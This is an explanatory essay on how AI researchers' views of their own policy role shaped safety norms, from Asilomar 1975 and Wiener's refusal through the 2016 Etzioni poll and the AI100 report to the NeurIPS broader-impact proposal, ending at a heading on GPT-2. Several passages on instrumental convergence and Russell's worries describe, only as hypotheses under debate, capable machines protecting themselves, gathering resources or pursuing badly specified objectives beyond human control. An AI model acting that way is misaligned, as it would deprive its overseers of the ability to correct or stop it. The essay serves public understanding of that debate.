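# How AI researchers' beliefs about their own policy role shaped safety norms

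## What does it mean for an AI researcher to have a policy role?

AI researchers design, train and study artificial intelligence systems, mostly in universities and technology companies. A researcher's policy role is the part they think they should play in decisions about the development, use and regulation of AI. Researchers disagree about how large that part should be. Some believe that their job ends once a system works, and that legislators, courts and the public should make the remaining decisions. Others sign petitions, advise governments or refuse to build certain things.

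The disagreement matters because researchers often know what a system can do before anyone outside the laboratory does, and they write many of the rules that directly govern the work, such as what a conference will publish or what a company will test before a release. Safety norms are shared expectations, written or unwritten, about preventing harm from AI. In the 2010s many prominent researchers thought regulation was premature. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies (the firms that develop the most capable general models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better ones. Researchers' beliefs may have driven the change in norms between those dates, but commercial interest, accidents and public opinion may have produced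 much of it regardless of those beliefs.

### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983), a sociologist, examined how scientists publicly separate science from everything else when something depends on it, rather than trying to define the difference himself, as philosophers had long done. He used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to mark off some other activity as non-science. They do this to extend their authority into territory held by other professions, to shut out rivals as amateurs or pseudoscientists, and to protect their autonomy by blaming people outside science for bad consequences.

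Gieryn's example of protecting autonomy dates from 1982. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that universities produce basic knowledge, not the know-how needed to make hardware, so the government should leave nearly all university research alone. But when the panel discussed funding, it stressed the connection between the two, reminding legislators that basic research is essential to technological progress. Gieryn did not accuse the panel of bad faith, because science is both pure and applied, and people with something at stake choose which aspect to describe.

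An AI researcher who says that laboratories make models and society decides what to do with them is drawing the same line as the panel. A researcher who says that only the builders of frontier models can grasp the danger is also doing boundary work, in this case using technical skill to claim authority over policy. One can ask what each researcher gains by drawing the line where they do.

### Four roles for a scientist

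The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. offers a more precise vocabulary in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). In its closing chapter, "Making sense of science in policy and politics", he argues that scientists can choose whether and how to engage in politics, and that their choice has consequences for science as well as for themselves. He derives four roles for scientists by crossing two disagreements. The first is about democracy. According to *American Scientist*, Pielke contrasts a view he names after James Madison, in which experts put their knowledge at the service of competing interests, with one he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, in which experts clarify the options for the people who decide. The second disagreement is about whether sound facts lead to sound policy on their own or only when experts work with the people who need those facts.

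The *pure scientist* wants no part in policy. In his newsletter introduction to the scheme, Pielke doubts that such people exist, since funders expect relevance, but some AI researchers describe themselves in nearly these terms. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy at all, because he found it "boring and distressing".

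A *science arbiter* answers decision-makers' factual questions without recommending policy. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took this role as chair of the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. The report summarised the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries, and left the choice of policy to governments.

An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* are issue advocates because they ask for one of the many things a government might do about automated AI research.

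An *honest broker* clarifies the available options or adds new ones. Pielke compares the role to a travel website, which shows customers where they could go and leaves the decision to them. Irene Solaiman came close to this role in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which sets out the ways a developer can release a model, from fully closed to fully open, and the trade-offs of each.

Pielke adds a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who presents a political preference as if it were a scientific finding. He thinks this is the fastest way to damage both science and politics. A researcher who announced that "the science" requires a pause in AI development would be a fair example, since evidence can help estimate a risk but cannot settle how much risk a society should accept.

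The labels describe individual statements better than people. Bengio also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which was plainly advocacy. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, is harder to classify. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he told a conference "I'm sounding the alarm", as MIT Sloan reported. That same week he told the Guardian "I'm not a policy guy", a remark that Royle (2023) repeats in *'Godfather of A.I.' says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*. He wanted people to worry but had no remedy to offer. Pielke insists that there are no other roles, and warns that scientists who call themselves mere communicators tend to slide into stealth advocacy. That warning seems too harsh on Hinton, who did not hide his aim.

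People at frontier companies may also be unable to act as honest brokers on the regulation of those companies. Pielke himself thinks individuals are bad at this role and that committees do it better. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a scholarly society for the social study of science, discusses an alternative from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. His "thoughtful partisan" admits that all analysis serves somebody's interests and tries to help solve a shared problem instead of narrowing the public's choice. This is probably a more realistic ideal for researchers with a salary and shares at stake.

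### Three routes from belief to norm

A researcher's belief about their proper role can become a norm in three ways, all older than modern AI: their own choices about what to build or publish, rules that a field, conference or company adopts, and pressure on governments.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, acted as an individual by refusing to share his work. When a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to help with a missile project, Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act", and that the scientists who worked on the bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He also promised not to publish any future work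 that militarists could use to do harm. According to The New York Review of Books, he resolved to have nothing more to do with government or industry and spent much of his time educating the public.

Wiener knew the company could get the paper elsewhere, so he described his protest as only "pro forma". He published the letter so that other scientists could make their own decisions if they received similar requests, and his refusal could become a norm only if enough of them also refused.

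In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that there are tasks computers ought not to do even if they can. He thought researchers should decline some projects, including speech recognition, which he feared would be used for surveillance. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book moralistic and incoherent in a review, and researchers kept working on speech recognition.

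Biologists took the second route. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking for a halt to research with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, until an international meeting could assess the hazards. Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* records 155 participants, 21 of them from the press. The organisers had limited attendance to people the session chairs chose, people doing or planning such research, and experts on its hazards. Participants voted by show of hands that most of the research could resume, provided every experiment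 had adequate physical and biological containment.

In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned that principle into guidelines. These graded physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and exit showers, and biological containment, by how poorly the host bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. At the middle biological level, on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive. The NIH paid for the vast majority of this research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Nobody has comparable power over frontier AI, which private companies largely fund.

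Asilomar became the standard example of scientists governing themselves, and AI researchers met at the same centre in 2017 to draw up their own principles. But Asilomar was also an example of the protection of autonomy that Gieryn describes. Berg later wrote that researchers had feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology, a remark that appears in *Trust in Science*, a study of proposed bans on gene editing. Researchers avoided only some of the restrictions. The National Library of Medicine's history finds that none of the legal controls legislators proposed in the 1970s became law, but Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, traces local regulation of recombinant DNA around Boston and argues that these rules helped the biotechnology industry there to operate. Some biologists regretted the effort. James Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional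 response", and in 1977 Berg told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", as Distillations recounts.

The guest list and agenda at Asilomar also mattered. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, although David Baltimore said when he opened the meeting that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for making them. One working group had wanted the conference to call for a treaty against military use. The Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme using the new methods.

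Late in 1945, physicists who had built the atomic bomb formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and lobbied Congress directly against a bill that they thought would give the military too much control over atomic research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge, though the scientists cannot take all the credit, because President Truman had also come to favour civilian control. They failed in their larger aim, international control of atomic weapons. In an appeal for the *Bulletin*, the physicist Leo Szilard (1947) described the United States and Russia as deadlocked and warned that six more months on the same course would probably put events beyond the control of both governments. He added that none of this surprised those who had worked on atomic energy during the war, because they had had time to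 think through the bomb's implications. Szilard was claiming a say in diplomacy on the grounds that he had done the physics, and some AI researchers now make the same kind of claim.

### What a public statement is evidence of

A signature shows the stance a person chose to take in public, but it is much weaker evidence of what that person believes. People signed *Pacing the Frontier* for different reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate, and hoped they would start coordinating before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on slowing the race. Christian Ryan of Anthropic stressed that American support matters for the free world's liberties. These three could easily disagree about what to do next. The site has 76 personal comments and 1,171 signatures, so most signers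 gave no public reason.

The signers' interests also make the statement harder to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them, and the statement describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A slowdown that bound every rival would relieve that pressure, so these signers could have been motivated by their companies' interests, sincere fear, or both, and we can't tell which from their signatures. News coverage also distorted the request. Euronews ran the headline *The people building AI now want governments to slow down the AI race* (2026), but the signers had asked for the tools that would make deliberate pacing possible.

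Researchers' silence about policy is no easier to interpret. In 1971 Berg asked Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, what he thought of a proposed recombinant DNA experiment, and Crick had nothing to say. Cobb found that Crick avoided the subject in public for years, but told a friend in a private letter that he would be reluctant to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria. The AI researcher who told Nathan and Hyams that policy was boring suggested, when pressed, that "you could regulate big tech". Many of their interviewees described their colleagues as indifferent to policy but had detailed proposals of their own. Nathan and Hyams say that scientists may care about policy more than they admit to one another, or that the study may have attracted unusually opinionated people, but they don't choose between these explanations. Anonymous surveys of a whole field are a better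 guide to what researchers believe, if enough people answer.

Showing that a statement had an effect takes still more evidence. The change has to come after the statement, someone has to have carried the idea to the people who made the change, and there should be some reason to think that events would have gone differently without it. The evidence for Asilomar is strong on the first two conditions, because the participants' recommendations went straight to the NIH committee that wrote the guidelines. The third is less certain, since legislators were also proposing controls. Most claims about AI researchers' influence rest on weaker evidence than this.

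### Turning points, 2015 to 2026

- January 2015: AI researchers sign an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial.
- June 2018: Google decides not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after thousands of employees protest.
- February 2019: OpenAI begins a staged release of its language model GPT-2, smaller versions first, citing possible misuse.
- February 2020: NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, announces that authors must discuss the broader impact of their work.
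- December 2020: Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, loses her job in a dispute over a paper on language models.
- March 2023: Researchers and executives sign an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google, and hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence warning about extinction.
- June 2024: Current and former employees of frontier companies publish an open letter claiming a right to warn the public.
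- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill that had divided leading researchers.
- July 2026: Employees of frontier companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- September 2026: An Anthropic researcher quits with a public warning, as Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*.

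## Why did leading researchers once call regulation premature or someone else's job?

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that machines far more intelligent than people might pursue their goals in ways nobody could stop. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave similar warnings that year, and journalists started asking AI researchers whether they agreed. Many of the famous dismissals of the next few years were answers to that question. The researchers were rejecting a claim about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They were usually not discussing a proposed law, and some who thought the claim absurd wanted governments to do a great deal about AI.

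In an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), Yoshua Bengio said he was not concerned by Musk's and Hawking's warnings about AI. He said such scenarios did not fit the way people were building AI and were "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". But later in the interview he said there was "a role for regulation everywhere". He didn't trust companies to manage the social effects of AI alone, because he thought their main aim was profit. He wanted laws or social norms to keep machines from killing people or deciding who goes to prison, and he thought society should prevent the use of AI to manipulate voters and consumers.

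So a researcher could dismiss the extinction scenario and still want regulation. Those who wanted to leave some or all policy alone, or leave it to other people, gave several reasons, which vary a lot in quality.

### The danger is too distant

Andrew Ng, who had led Google's deep learning project and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this view in a February 2015 interview, reproduced in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might be crowded and polluted one day, he argued, but nobody could usefully work on that yet. He thought evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to work on it productively. He repeated the comparison at a conference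 a year later (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and again to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

Older researchers agreed with him. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, said in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, that discussing such things so early was ridiculous because AI was "eons away".

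Ng's evidence was that translation systems had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. That was reasonable in 2015, but it supports the claim that existing methods were missing something much better than it supports his estimate of "hundreds of years", which now looks far too long.

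The field's record of short-range forecasts should also have made people cautious about calling human-level AI remote. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that a machine that could describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told The New Yorker that the system only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. That may have been true, but his prediction had been about the task. Bengio had a similar experience in his own laboratory. He told Ford that the captioning results of 2014 amazed him, and that a year earlier he would have said they could not come so soon. When Ford pressed him for the date of human-level AI, he was sure it would not come in the next few years but refused to guess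 further "because we have no clue", which also meant he couldn't be confident that it was remote.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, liked to tell his colleagues a story about nuclear physics. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard, the physicist who later appealed for international control of atomic weapons, read the remark in a newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The story shows how quickly an eminent expert can turn out to be wrong, but not how often this happens, and AI researchers had a long history of promising too much.

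Even a correct forecast would not have settled the matter, because preparation also takes time. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research said they expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted work to begin at once because they thought making such machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. To answer them, Ng would have had to show that the safety work could be done quickly or that nothing useful could be done yet. He asserted the second, but his Mars comparison illustrates that claim rather than proving it.

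Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, told Ford that people were worrying about how to invent the brake and the safety belt before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine. He said the engine was the harder problem. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes him as writing that year that until someone had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous and intelligent machines, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The engine analogy works if the first machines are weak enough for engineers to learn from crashes, but Russell worried about a first failure that nobody could undo.

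LeCun also made an argument that didn't depend on dates, telling Ford that the desire to take over the world is correlated with testosterone, not intelligence. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) added that AI never had to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate. The essay set off a long argument on Facebook with Russell, Bengio and others, which a forum user preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to protect itself and gather resources, even without a survival instinct. LeCun granted that engineers would make mistakes, as they had with early jetliners that lost their wings. But he denied that there was a high risk of "accidentally building existential threats to humanity", as quoted in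 AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. He expected people to train good values into machines much as they raise children. The underlying disagreement was whether the errors in that training would be small and correctable, and neither side had systems on which to test this.

Some sceptics also argued that concern about a distant danger was drawing attention away from nearer ones. Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, asked Ng whether AI was a threat. Ng answered that self-driving cars might affect 3.5 million American truck drivers, that government and business leaders needed "to have a serious conversation about that", and that talk of killer robots was an unnecessary distraction. In 2017 he went further and complained that hype about evil AI was being used to cover up job losses. Ng was therefore telling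 government which problem to look at, rather than asking it to stay out. Bengio also complained about where attention was going, though he thought it fine for some people to study the extinction question. Nobody in this dispute produced evidence that concern about one problem had reduced action on the other.

Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, later tried to make the distance argument testable. In 2020 he listed signs that advanced AI was near, which he called "canaries" in the coal mine. According to a reader's notes in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, they included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He thought it would be too late by the time a machine passed the full test. His list improves on the Mars comparison because it commits the sceptic to changing course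 at a known point. But researchers disagreed about what the signs meant. LeCun had told Ford two years earlier that the Turing test was too easy to trick and that, to some extent, it had already "been and gone".

### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni had also tried to settle the question of distance by asking the experts. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour it gives for long and significant contributions. The survey had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 fellows who replied, a response rate of 41 per cent:

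| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported this in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He counted 92.5 per cent of the fellows as agreeing with him because he treated anything more than 25 years off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

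Russell was one of the 54 who had chosen "more than 25 years", yet he thought superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Dafoe replied that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Bostrom had asked about threats in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. By their account, more than half of his respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance or an existential catastrophe. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could as easily have run the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

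Dafoe and Russell were right about this. The two surveys hardly conflict even on dates. The median respondent in Bostrom's poll gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which was more than 25 years away, and superintelligence would presumably come later. Etzioni's top category would include both a fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years and one who expected it in a thousand, so his numbers can't support Ng's timescale either. Etzioni's poll does show that hardly any of the fellows who answered expected superintelligence soon.

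In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that scientists should assess claims about risk with data. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat". His question also did not cover regulation or researchers' role in it, although people on both sides used the answers to argue about whether anyone needed to act.

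### "AI" is too broad to regulate

The most considered statement against general regulation appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). It was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that plans to review the state of AI every five years for a century. A panel of seventeen people, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, wrote the report. Brooks and Etzioni were members, along with researchers from Microsoft and from X, Google's sister company for experimental projects. The panel also included the law professor Ryan Calo, who had argued two years earlier for a federal robotics commission.

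The panel's consensus was that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided" because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one domain to another. The panel added in its next sentence that various industries would, over time, need "distinct, appropriate, regulations" for software that uses AI. Some people who quoted the panel left out that second sentence, including Etzioni himself in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a 2017 article in Issues in Science and Technology that he wrote with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni.

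The chapter as a whole is less hostile to government than the famous sentence. The panel's first recommendation was that government at every level acquire technical expertise in AI, because officials without it might block a good application or accept the industry's assurances about a bad one. The panel also wanted to remove legal obstacles that could stop outsiders from examining proprietary systems. Its model for regulation was privacy law. It cited a comparison which found that detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to treat compliance as a checklist, while broad duties in the United States and Germany, backed by tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, had led companies to take privacy seriously. But the panel also warned that "scare-mongering" could turn people against useful technology, and that clumsy regulation could stifle innovation or push it abroad.

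The argument from breadth was a strong objection to a single law covering medical software, drones and film recommendations. It depended on the panel's stated premise that no general-purpose AI existed and that each application needed years of specialised research. If that is so, each industry's regulator can deal with the systems in that industry. The premise failed once one language model could write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts, because some risks then came from the model itself and not from any industry that used it. The panel had noticed a small version of this problem in software, where developers build from shared components. To its members, it seemed wrong either to hold every component to the standard of the most critical use or to let safety-critical products contain unregulated components. They called the trade-off difficult and did not resolve it.

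### Tools are neutral

In an interview quoted by Splinter, Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, said that all technologies are "inherently neutral" and can be used for good or bad. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar argument about jobs and inequality. He told Ford in 2018 that whether higher productivity turned out well depended entirely on the social system, and that the unfair division of its benefits had "nothing to do with technology". On this view, researchers make the tool and society should govern its use. LeCun later applied the idea to legislation, saying in April 2023 that he was all for regulating products but did not see the point of regulating research and development.

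Hassabis acted as though he was still responsible for how AI was used, even if the technology itself was neutral. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind required that nobody use its work for espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee the research as it approached human-level AI. He concluded that "we have to make sure that it's used responsibly", and "we" plainly included the people who built it.

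The neutrality argument works well for deliberate misuse, since a government can punish the misuser, but less well for harms that nobody intends. LeCun himself told Ford that systems learn the biases in their training data, and a biased system treats people unfairly even when its user means well. Russell feared a similar problem on a far larger scale, in which a machine competently pursues an objective its designers specified badly. In both cases the fault is in the design, and someone has to deal with it before anyone uses the product.

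Rules on the uses of AI could still be very strict. In July 2015, at the field's main international conference, AI and robotics researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on weapons able to select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control". More than 20,000 people signed, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The signatories included Hassabis, but also people who were not AI researchers, such as Hawking, Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

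The Etzionis thought superintelligence "too speculative" to justify any controls on AI research, even ones researchers imposed on themselves. But in the same article they called it sensible to pause the development of killing machines until the nations of the world agreed on limits, and they wanted countries to explore a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2018 Oren Etzioni published an article titled "Should AI Technology be Regulated? Yes, and Here's How". Bengio also campaigned against autonomous weapons while dismissing existential risk. Not everyone supported a ban. LeCun told Ford that he completely disagreed with Russell's description of such weapons as weapons of mass destruction, and expected armies to use AI for more precise operations.

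Researchers who wanted to protect research freedom could easily support a weapons ban, because it would prohibit work far removed from what most laboratories did. This does not mean the signers were insincere. Google employees, by contrast, opposed work at their own company in 2018, when they protested its Pentagon contract, Project Maven.

### Someone else would build it anyway

At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, a reporter for The New Yorker overheard Hinton, who then worked for Google, talking with Bostrom. Hinton said he did not expect AI to match people before 2070 and thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

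Hinton's answer to Bostrom in 2015 reminded the reporter of Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Hinton was giving a motive, and he was honest enough not to present it as a justification. He did not claim that the technology was safe. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. His later decision to warn the public was therefore less of a reversal than it seemed, since he had doubted human control all along and had only shortened his estimate of the time left.

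Hinton didn't say what the usual arguments were, but one of them must be that the work will go on regardless. The Etzionis argued in 2017 that the "genie has already left the bottle" because governments, companies and universities in many countries do AI research, which makes international regulation very hard. They also stressed that restraint would sacrifice benefits, since AI was already helping to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions.

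The premise about other countries is often true. If one laboratory stops and its rivals don't, it may lose influence and prevent nothing. But this is a reason to seek an agreement that binds the rivals too, and such agreements sometimes work. The halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 held because every laboratory observed it. The Etzionis reasoned the same way about weapons, crediting the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a main reason that South Africa, Brazil and Argentina gave up their nuclear programmes. They could fairly reply that a weapon is a narrower thing to ban than a field of research. Yet they conceded that the line between autonomous weapons and other military software is "exceedingly difficult to draw", so they can't distinguish the two cases by how hard a ban would be to enforce. They can distinguish them by the benefits that would be lost, which is the better argument.

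Bengio gave Ford one small piece of evidence that refusal can matter. He had signed a letter aimed at KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be moving towards killer robot research. He said the letter was working, because KAIST had assured the signers that it would avoid military systems without a human in the loop. However, this was only one institution's promise, reported by one of the campaigners, and another laboratory may have done the work instead.

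### Alarm would bring back the AI winter

AI researchers remember the "AI winters", periods when interest in the field fell and its funding dried up. Those who worked on neural networks had an especially hard time. Hinton recalled that in the early 1970s almost everybody in AI thought neural networks were finished, and Bengio recalled that very few groups still worked on them around 2000. By 2015, neural networks had been successful for about three years, and some thought public fear of AI might make interest and funding fall again. The AI100 panel worried that fear and suspicion would slow the technology or drive it underground. LeCun may have had a related concern. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), he said in a recorded discussion that people should talk about the risk but not act on it yet, partly because the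 public already overestimated it.

There is little historical support for this argument. In an appendix, the AI100 panel attributed the winter of the 1980s to a lack of significant practical successes. Funders left out of disappointment, not fear, which suggests that researchers who feared another winter should have worried more about exaggerated promises than about exaggerated dangers. Hinton thought even that risk had passed by 2018, since speech recognition and machine translation were already working products. Alarm about AI also attracted some funding. Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and academics applied for it.

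Fear for their own reputations probably kept more people quiet. Bostrom told The New Yorker that the subject had traditionally attracted cranks, and that academics did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot" types. A young researcher could believe the danger was real and still see that the harm to their reputation would outweigh anything they achieved by saying so. The number who kept quiet for this reason is unknown because they left no record of it.

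### The minority who wanted to start early

Russell, a respected AI researcher, published a warning about advanced AI with Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark in April 2014, before Bostrom's book came out. His argument assumed only that people might one day deploy something more intelligent than themselves with the wrong objective and be unable to take it back. It did not depend on superintelligence being near or on machines becoming conscious or malicious. Some critics complained that this ignored AI's benefits. He and Dafoe compared them to people who think cheap electricity is a reason not to study reactor meltdowns.

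In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, convened experts at Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists had debated recombinant DNA. Some participants wanted a pause, according to the Etzionis, but the group decided there was not yet any reason to halt research. In January 2015 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, gathered AI researchers, lawyers and safety advocates in Puerto Rico. Tegmark said someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Many prominent researchers signed the open letter that followed, which called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial".

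Deep learning had started to work between the two meetings, which probably changed the mood more than any argument did. The letter was also easy to sign because it called for research, which researchers like to do and funders would pay for, and not for government restrictions. Someone who agreed with Ng about killer robots could sign it in good conscience. People who wanted regulation in these years were more often outsiders, such as Musk, who said he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, and the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who proposed a government agency to certify the safety of AI programs.

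The Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017 went further. The Future of Life Institute again brought researchers together, with economists, lawyers and philosophers, and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. One is that AI researchers and policymakers should have a healthy exchange. Another is that the designers and builders of advanced AI are stakeholders in the moral implications of its use and misuse, with a responsibility to shape them. This contradicts the view that researchers make tools and other people are responsible for the consequences. A third is that systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Employees of frontier companies took up this subject nine years later in *Pacing the Frontier*.

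It is hard to show that the principles changed anyone's conduct. Unlike the biologists, the AI researchers had no funder to enforce their principles, which also did not specify who would check whether a signer's company complied or what would happen if it didn't.

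## How did publication and peer review come to include questions of harm?

No one enforced the Asilomar AI Principles, but AI researchers did control access to the field's main conferences, where most of their colleagues wanted a place. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where other researchers review each submission and recommend whether to accept it. In March 2018 Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues proposed in *It's Time to Do Something* that reviewers use this power to make authors write about the harm their work could do. Two years later the NeurIPS conference adopted a version of the idea.

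### The proposal to reviewers

The twelve authors belonged to a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. They complained that computer scientists wrote only about the benefits of their work, and compared this to doctors describing a treatment without its side effects. They wanted reviewers to require every paper and grant proposal to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Reviewers could start to judge what was reasonable by asking whether a harm had received significant press coverage.

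Under this proposal, reviewers could reject a paper for failing to discuss its harms, but not because the research was harmful. Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should still publish work that would do more harm than good, but they wanted employers to count a pattern of choosing such projects against a researcher, as they would plagiarism. They were stricter about grant proposals, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that would hurt them.

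Under the proposal, authors would also name the laws or technologies that could reduce the harm. The inventor of a system for paying strangers to do small online tasks, for example, might call for minimum wage laws that covered those workers. Hecht and colleagues expected this to increase support for such policies among computer scientists. In Pielke's terms, they were asking people who had only meant to publish an algorithm to become issue advocates.

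Many computer scientists did not want to predict the harms of their work. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) quotes a commenter who wrote that engineers "are not philosophers" and lack the tools for the task. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student working on software that follows a person from one camera to another, said that researchers cannot control what bad people do with new technology. Hecht and colleagues had already argued that authors predict the future whenever they claim their work will help people, so uncertainty is no excuse for predicting only the good effects. This argument shows that the usual practice was one-sided, but it doesn't show that engineers are good at these forecasts. An author could also accept the argument and stop claiming benefits instead of predicting harms.

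Several researchers told Axios that worry about advances in AI and technology's role in the 2016 US election had made the issue urgent. Researchers' beliefs therefore changed partly in response to public events. The change also spread beyond people worried about privacy and jobs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on existential risk, quotes the proposal at length and follows it by considering the possible side effects of the research that the report itself recommends.

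### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

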